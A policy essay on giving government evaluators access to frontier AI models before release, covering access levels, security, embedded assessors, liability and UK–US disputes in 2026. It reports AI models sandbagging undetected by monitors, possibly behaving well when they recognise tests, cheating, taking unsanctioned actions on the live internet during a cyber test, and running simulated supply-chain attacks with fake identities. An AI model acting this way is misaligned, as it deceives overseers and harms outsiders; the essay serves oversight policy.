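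A state that did this would depend on a federal agency it doesn't control. If CAISI lost staff or stopped testing a category of risk, its tests could become less thorough without any change in California law. The state would need to be able to withdraw recognition quickly, as it can when a federal reporting standard no longer matches its own. If it did, developers would have to return to private auditors, perhaps shortly before a launch, and that uncertainty would make the reward less useful to them. But automatic recognition would leave California relying on tests that might no longer be adequate.

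## What the law must specify so that access is useful

Suppose a law requires developers to "give the government evaluator access to the model before release". A developer could comply by opening an account for the testers on a Friday afternoon, with every filter switched on and a limit of a few hundred questions a day, and then launching a newer version of the model on Monday. The testers would learn almost nothing. The same could happen under a voluntary agreement, an inspection power or a compliance route, because all of them depend on what "access" means.

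Existing rules mostly do not define "access". According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held an event on what access outside evaluators need. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that the field still has no shared working definition of access. Without one, a judge would have little basis for deciding whether a developer had given enough.

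### What "access" has to cover

Most importantly, the law must specify which version of a model testers receive. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model. This checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Testers who had seen only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated what the model could do. The law must therefore specify how close the tested version has to be to the released one. It must also specify whether testers get a version without safeguards.

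Depth of access is how far testers can look inside the model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and may let testers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). White-box access lets testers see all of the model's internal calculations and change them.

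If, for example, a model produced a certain dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collected 1,000 answers would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's output probabilities, the tester could calculate how likely that instruction is without waiting for it to appear. The calculation covers only the wording the tester thought of, but it is still useful because a popular product answers so many prompts that even very rare outputs matter.

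Testers also need tools and a computing budget. A model that can run code and search files may succeed at a task that it fails in a plain chat window, and a tight limit on queries can leave too few results to be statistically meaningful. Testers need time to adapt their tests, fix faults and repeat runs. They need background information, such as the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model) and the results of the developer's own tests. They also need the freedom to report what they find, since a developer that can veto publication can give generous access and still block unfavourable findings.

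### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine depth and information into three access levels. They recommend at least 20 business days for the first two and longer for the third.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What testers can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about the developer's own tests | Obvious dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, and abilities that appear only after further training |
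| AL2, grey-box | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A more reliable upper limit on capability, and specific holes in the filters | Behaviour that shows up only in the internal calculations |
| AL3, white-box | Adds full access to the internal calculations and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | Hidden capabilities and signs of deliberate underperformance | Uncertain, because the evidence comes from open models |

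Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is the best reason to want more than black-box access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its Astra model could, when prompted to, underperform in tests without being detected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. A tester with black-box access, who sees only the model's answers, could mistake such a model for a weak one.

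The first group considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. This seems fair, since companies had provided most of its components to someone at some point. AL3 is more speculative because, when the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on a closed model. The advantages of doing so are inferred from work on open models.

Extra access of one kind can't always make up for a lack of another. Access to word probabilities can save testers some time because they need fewer samples, but a complete description of the training data would not reveal a hidden trigger that could be found only by inspecting the model's internals. A developer that gives testers only three days with the model can't make up for it with thousands of pages of documents.

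A statute should list the items it requires rather than use the labels, because experts already use the labels differently and a developer could choose whichever reading suited it. The January paper puts the model's raw written reasoning and its system prompt in AL1. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, borrow the same three labels but put both in AL2.

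### What evaluators have actually received

Published accounts show that evaluators' access is sometimes deep and often short. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's own report on the model. The EU's code, published about two months earlier, recommends 20 business days. Apollo also questioned what the model's low rate of deception meant, because the model may have behaved well after recognising that it was being tested. Investigating such doubts takes extra experiments, and a week leaves little time for them.

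The paper also cites the American and British institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, to support the view that longer testing could lead to clearer conclusions. Both institutes got much deeper access when they tested safeguards in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters, along with details of how these worked, the scores they produced and weaknesses the companies already knew about. The developers had good reason to help, since the testers were finding flaws for them to fix. They may share less when the tests are meant to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

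The cheating that UK AISI reported in July 2026 is a reason to give testers full records of what a model did and the time to read them.

Readers often can't tell how much weight to give a published result, because reports describe access inconsistently. A law could fix this with little extra work by requiring every report to state which version of the model the evaluator tested, for how many days, with what limits on use, and what the evaluator asked for but did not get.

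### Keeping models and secrets safe

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access to their models. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

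The RUSI framework sorts these dangers into seven kinds, including theft of the model, tampering, leaked passwords, and accounts that stay open after the work ends. It rates how much each type of access adds to each danger. Permission to alter a model's internals carries the most risk, while asking the model questions carries some of the least, though a rival could still use a large collection of answers to train a copy. The framework covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, but a thief would want the same files from either. Its ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from counts of actual incidents, and Google supported the project.

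Most of the proposed safeguards are ordinary security practice. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and give testers a controlled connection, which allows some grey-box and white-box methods. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each tester did, and contracts can require evaluators to delete data and report breaches. Legislators can therefore require fairly deep access without asking for a copy of the weights, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials request.

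However, testing on a developer's servers exposes the evaluator's secrets. The developer would see every question in its logs, including any based on intelligence about real weapons programmes, and could train its next model to do well on them. For classified tests, the law should let the evaluator run the model in a secure government facility. The government would then have to protect the model to a standard that an independent security body had checked, because a theft would harm the public as well as the company.

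Classified findings are also a problem, because a developer can't fix a danger it isn't allowed to know about. The evaluator could share the full result with a few developer staff who hold security clearance, and give the other engineers a version that names the behaviour to remove without explaining how it could lead to harm. Smaller developers may have no cleared staff, so the government would need to vet some of their employees before the first test.

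Trade secrets are easier to protect, but a confidentiality agreement isn't enough. A court can order a company or its assessor to hand over records, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the American bank Capital One. Public bodies may also have to release records under freedom-of-information laws. American law exempts trade secrets, but the British exemption does not apply if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. A testing law should specify which material stays confidential and require the evaluator to warn the developer of any legal demand for it, where the law allows.

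### Assessors inside the company

Evaluators who connect remotely can test a model but not the company that develops it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work at the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The assessment found that the monitors missed some agent activity altogether. Anthropic fixed one of the faults in less than 24 hours. METR thought another flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure.

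METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident on site. They planned to stay two days but needed six. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. There was so much material that they used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of it, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model use.

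Working inside the company can also both help and harm evaluators' independence. Embedded evaluators can compare what managers tell them with what they see, and ask an engineer about any discrepancy the same day. But they work on company laptops, under company supervision, beside people they may come to like. Staff may also guard what they say, or move awkward discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, but they may be more tempted by the prospect of a job at the company, because developers pay so much better.

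Banking and nuclear regulators have for decades faced the risk that inspectors become too close to the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. The paper on embedded assessments suggests similar waiting periods, rotation of staff, disclosure of conflicts, and a review of the findings by colleagues who work elsewhere. Rotation would be hard for a body as small as CAISI, since each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Review by outside colleagues would be easier and should probably come first.

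Control over publication matters at least as much. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The paper recommends narrower redaction rights, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a statement of whether any redactions affect the conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, but those promises are voluntary. Two short pilots also provide little evidence of how a permanent arrangement would work.

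### Responsibility for harm during a test

Testing can endanger outsiders. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber evaluation. It later found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started on 25 July, according to its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

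Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone had suffered a loss, the developers could have blamed the institute's set-up and the institute could have blamed the models.

The law should set rules for containment, disclosure and liability before testing begins. Evaluators should keep dangerous tests off the live internet unless a senior official approves the connection and someone who can stop the test monitors it. Developers should have to disclose any dangerous behaviour they have already seen. An evaluator that breaks its containment rules should be liable for the resulting damage, as should a developer that hides a known danger.

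Someone harmed by a test shouldn't have to work out whether the evaluator or the developer was at fault. Evaluators and developers can agree not to sue each other over good-faith testing, but that doesn't prevent a hospital from suing if a test damages its computers. Suing the government can also be difficult. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for officials' negligence but excludes many that arise from policy judgements, which might include a decision to connect a test to the internet. A better rule would have the government compensate the victim first, then recover the money from the developer if the developer had withheld a warning.

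### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration in plain words, which lawyers would need to adapt to each country's law.

1. **Version.** The developer must provide the version it intends to release, and a matching version without refusal training or filters. If it then changes the model in a way that could affect the results, it must provide the new version and allow time to repeat the affected tests. It may release urgent security fixes at once if it tells the evaluator.
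2. **Depth.** The evaluator may see the model's written reasoning, word probabilities and filter responses, and may fine-tune the model. It may examine the internal calculations if it explains in writing why a question about severe risk requires this. The developer must provide the tools and computing power that a capable user could have.
3. **Time and information.** The evaluator must have at least 20 working days with working access before release. The period starts when it has the model, the system prompt, the developer's own test results and a technical contact. It pauses whenever the developer interrupts access.
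4. **Reporting.** The evaluator decides on its conclusions and publishes them with a description of its access. The developer has ten working days to correct errors and request the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details. It may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
5. **Security and harm.** The evaluator must limit access to vetted staff, keep logs, contain its tests and report any breach within 24 hours. The government compensates outsiders whom a test harms, and may recover the cost from a developer that hid a known danger.
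6. **Poor access.** The evaluator must tell the developer what is missing within two working days of noticing it. If the developer disagrees, the regulator decides within five working days. Until the developer supplies what is missing, it has not given access under this law.

The clause requires roughly AL2, with white-box methods available if needed. Twenty working days is a minimum taken from the EU code, and some tests will take longer. Even the minimum would use 28 of the 30 calendar days in the American AI Security Act's first review period, leaving almost no time to write up the results. A bill with that timetable would need a longer initial period or routine use of its extension.

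#### Attached to a testing duty

If testing is mandatory, the clause defines what a developer must submit before the review period begins. A developer that released a model without giving complete access would face the same penalty as one that had submitted nothing.

The minimum period would also add a wait of at least 20 working days to a test-and-report duty. Legislators who don't want a waiting period would have to accept that some results will arrive after launch.

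#### Attached to a compliance route

Under a compliance route, the evaluator would issue a short certificate stating that the developer had met the first three points of the clause. The certificate would earn the developer the legal credit but would not cover whether the model was safe. A developer that didn't want to provide this much could choose another accepted proof, but it couldn't earn credit by giving the evaluator only a few days with a filtered chatbot.

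Better access also makes sharing more expensive, which could drive developers to private audits instead. In the earlier example, a developer shared its model for $4 million because a private audit cost $6 million. If the new requirements raised the cost of sharing to $7 million, it would switch to the audit. The law should therefore hold private auditors to the same minimum requirements for model version, depth of access and time when they assess the same risks, which would raise the price of the audit too. The regulator should also check a sample of the certificates, because an evaluator worried about losing developers to private firms might certify access that was barely good enough.

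## When the developer is in another country

A government that hosts no leading AI developer can set conditions for selling models in its market and fine companies that break them, but it can't force a foreign company to disobey its home government. If British law required Anthropic to give UK AISI a model and American law forbade it, Anthropic could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. Otherwise it would almost certainly obey American law, because the US government can do far more to an American company than Britain can by blocking its sales there.

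### The autumn of 2026, in order

Until September, Britain had better access than any other foreign government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing that spring. After the June export controls, foreign organisations fell behind American ones in access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with government approval and was still discussing international partners with officials.

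Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It offered the model only to US organisations and said it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to add domestic and international partners, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. This suggests that officials had a say in foreign access, but not that they told Anthropic to exclude the UK AI Security Institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it didn't have the model. He added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, Mint reports. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

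On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The British test of Astra could fit that policy if American officials had finished reviewing the model first, but nobody has said publicly whether they had. A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but neither the White House nor the companies confirmed it when reporters asked.

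In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts Claude Opus 5.5, released two days earlier, as Anthropic's second refusal that month. However, Anthropic had not confirmed that it withheld the model from the institute.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited talks at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland.

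Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, and Politico's story had not mentioned its developer, Google. His statement therefore didn't establish that OpenAI and Anthropic had both resumed sharing. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer, since Anthropic had released it 41 days before Narayan spoke, and he didn't say whether the institute had received it.

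Better evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. OpenAI was evidently giving the institute deep access again, though it's unclear from the published accounts whether it shared GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute plans further tests on other companies' models.

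When asked in October how long the new access would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### What a British law would have changed

A British testing duty would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. The EU's powers probably didn't cover it for the same reason. Parliament could write a wider law covering any model that might harm people in Britain, but Britain would have trouble enforcing it against a company that could answer that its own government controlled access to the model.

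The duty would have mattered more for models on general sale. Washington's reported request was not a legal order, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that British law required them to share before selling in Britain. They might then have shared the models, or persuaded American officials to finish sooner. But the administration could have turned its request into an order, as it had shown in June. In that case the companies would have had to delay their British launches.

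Apple made a similar choice in February 2025. Britain had reportedly ordered it to give the authorities access to encrypted data, and Apple responded by no longer offering new British customers its strongest protection for cloud storage. American officials then pressed the British government to back down. In a dispute over an AI model, British customers could likewise lose the product without the government getting to test it.

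Keeping a model off the British market would also do little to protect Britain, because a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a British hospital. It would also deprive the government's own defenders of a useful tool. According to Narayan, British officials have used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. A minister who banned the best model because its developer hadn't submitted it for testing would have to justify making those departments use a worse one.

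Under a compliance route, the companies could have obeyed both governments by withholding a model from UK AISI and giving the British regulator an American firm's audit instead. The product would have stayed on sale, but UK AISI wouldn't have had the model.

Private British testers might get access that the British government doesn't. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will see some models before release under OpenAI's November agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo as part of the testing industry that has grown up around UK AISI. The White House's request reportedly covered the government institute and not private firms. But Washington could easily extend it to them, so Britain shouldn't treat those firms as a dependable way round a US restriction.

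Only an agreement between the two governments would have dealt with the American request itself. Britain and the United States have resolved a similar conflict over police evidence. American law generally barred US technology companies from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign police, so British investigators had to go through the US government and often waited months. An agreement in force since October 2022 removed that barrier for serious crimes, and British authorities can now send an order straight to the company. The company's duty to comply comes from British law, and the agreement ensures that American law doesn't prevent the company from complying.

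An AI agreement could work the same way. Washington would promise not to stop developers from sharing covered models with UK AISI after a certain date, and Britain could either require the sharing by law or rely on the developers' cooperation. A president could still withdraw, but the agreement could require six months' notice. Developers release models often enough that this notice would protect access to at least the next few, and it would give Britain time to negotiate.

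### Why Washington wants to go first, and what allies lose

The anonymous official said the purpose of reviewing models first was to secure American systems before partners got the models. This is sensible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired those flaws, and every additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. American officials could also point to UK AISI's accident in July, when agents it was testing acted on the live internet.

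These concerns justify a short delay better than a long one. British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so they are exposed to the same flaws. According to Help Net Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing UK AISI, said in December that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. A 30-day wait would use up a sixth to a quarter of the time hospitals and power companies have to prepare before anyone could download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

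The case for allies running their own tests is that a government shouldn't have to take another country's word about a threat to its own people. Washington uses a classified standard to decide which models are dangerous enough for early review, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, so an ally can't check whether a delay is justified. Even in the US, groups on the left and right wrote to the administration asking it to publish its security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

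British tests have also produced evidence useful outside Britain. In September UK AISI reported that in 29.2% of simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks, which spread malicious code through software that other people rely on. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), the model created fake identities to get its code into simulated open-source projects. The US government's CAISI had stopped publishing its results by then, but American companies could still learn about such behaviour from UK AISI.

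The Zero Energy results show why the details matter. The two Astra models succeeded where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, and the National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising British organisations to patch flaws within hours. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and a fault in its set-up gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended. The institute also called its findings a minimum estimate of what the models can do. An ally that received only a one-line warning from Washington couldn't judge how far to rely on such a result.

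Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If so, a rule that keeps the British institute waiting also deprives the American government of help with work for which it is short of staff. On balance, the security argument supports giving US agencies a head start of a few weeks, but not leaving their allies without a date for access.

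### Conditions on a larger market

Britain could strengthen its market conditions by adopting them jointly with other countries. A developer might accept the loss of withdrawing from Britain only, but withdrawing from Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada at once would be a much larger one. The countries would need to agree on one set of tests, or developers could fairly complain that each country was adding its own delay.

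The EU's experience shows that a large market and a new law don't automatically bring early access to frontier models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*, whereas UK AISI had tested it before release under a voluntary agreement. This case doesn't show that the AI Office's legal powers are useless, because the office may never have used them to ask for the model.

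The US government may also retaliate. It already treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to Punto Informatico, and could respond to a joint testing requirement with tariffs. The dispute need not be about AI. After the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to US software if it regulated online speech less.

### Testing together

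In 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to AISI. Late that year they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. The cooperation continued after the change of administration in Washington. In September 2025, UK AISI described joint work with CAISI on the two companies' safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). Both governments also helped test Fable 5 in 2026.

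By the end of 2026, there was less public evidence of joint work. The British government still said it worked closely with Washington on testing, and evaluators in the United States use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. But a US security company and Britain's own cyber agency helped with Zero Energy, and no American government role appears in the published accounts. The 2024 agreement also did not prevent the White House's request two years later. A new agreement would have to specify what each side must do and by when.

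Joint testing could address much of the American security concern. A few British specialists with security clearance could work alongside CAISI's staff in a secure American facility, so the model would never leave the United States. They could bring their own tests and take home the results. Britain would need the right to choose some of the questions and report its conclusions to its own ministers without American approval, because otherwise its staff would only be helping with an American test.

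The same arrangement would be harder to extend to many countries. Ten teams in one facility would get in each other's way, and each would increase the risk of a leak. Sharing detailed results can also be dangerous, since a method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities may help a rival developer build a stronger model. The countries could instead send one joint team, or let a small group test the model and give the others a less detailed report.

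### Accepting American results

Accepting CAISI's results in place of British ones makes most sense for standard tests that both institutes run in the same way. It makes less sense for questions on which British ministers have their own intelligence, or when CAISI can't share its full results because they are classified.

Relying on another country's safety checks can go wrong, as it did when aviation regulators around the world leaned heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After a second crash in March 2019, China, Britain and the EU grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did, and the EU carried out its own review before letting it fly again. They could do so because they still employed people able to question the American findings. If Britain accepted every CAISI result and let UK AISI's testing skills decline, it would lose that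 ability.

UK AISI should therefore repeat a few of the tests each year, even if it has CAISI's full results. That would keep its staff in practice and show ministers when to stop relying on the American results.

### A fixed date for allies

If Washington insists on going first, allies could most usefully negotiate a date for their own testing to start. Executive Order 14409 allows a US review of up to 30 days. If 28 calendar days of British testing (the EU code's 20 working days) began only after a full 30-day review, the two would take 58 days, and developers would have good reason to launch without waiting for the British tests.

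The tests could overlap. US agencies might have the model to themselves for 15 days, which would give them time to find the most urgent flaws in American systems. UK AISI would then receive the model, and both reviews would finish by day 43. That would add 13 days to the American review instead of 28.

The agreement should let the developer share the model on day 15 unless the US government objects in writing. If officials object, they should have to give a new date and at least tell the British government what kind of danger they have found. The agreement would also have to cover models released only to American organisations, because otherwise the US government could repeat the Mythos 5.1 episode without breaking the agreement.

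A fixed date would not bind the developer, which could still decline to share on day 15. To bind the developer, Britain could impose its own testing duty on models sold there, much as it uses its own orders under the police evidence agreement.

### What an ally can offer

Britain had no legal claim to the models in October, so it had to rely on persuasion. It can offer expertise. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star. Developers get skilled testers for free, and American agencies could get a second opinion. In return for access to the model and results, Britain could also share intelligence about weapons programmes or hacking groups, which could support tests that CAISI can't design by itself.

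Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that this will be enough. He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web. In his view, Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and may regard foreign institutes that depend on American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. His prediction looked stronger in September than by December, when UK AISI was publishing results on OpenAI's newest model. But he is right that expertise loses its value as a bargaining chip if the United States builds its own or stops caring what the tests find.

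Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should prepare by doing more work that doesn't depend on early access. For instance, it could study ways to verify developers' claims about their systems, a field in which a country outside the US–China rivalry might be trusted as a neutral party. This work would keep the institute useful if access were interrupted again, though it couldn't replace tests of the newest models.

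Allies also have some bargaining power as customers. RUSI warns that sudden restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A British group that includes the defence company BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It may never match the leading American models, but the US government has a commercial and strategic interest in keeping such customers.

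Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a global agreement on AI when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports, so a narrow agreement with Washington on dates and access looks more achievable. The administration has already changed its mind once, after a few weeks of British lobbying.
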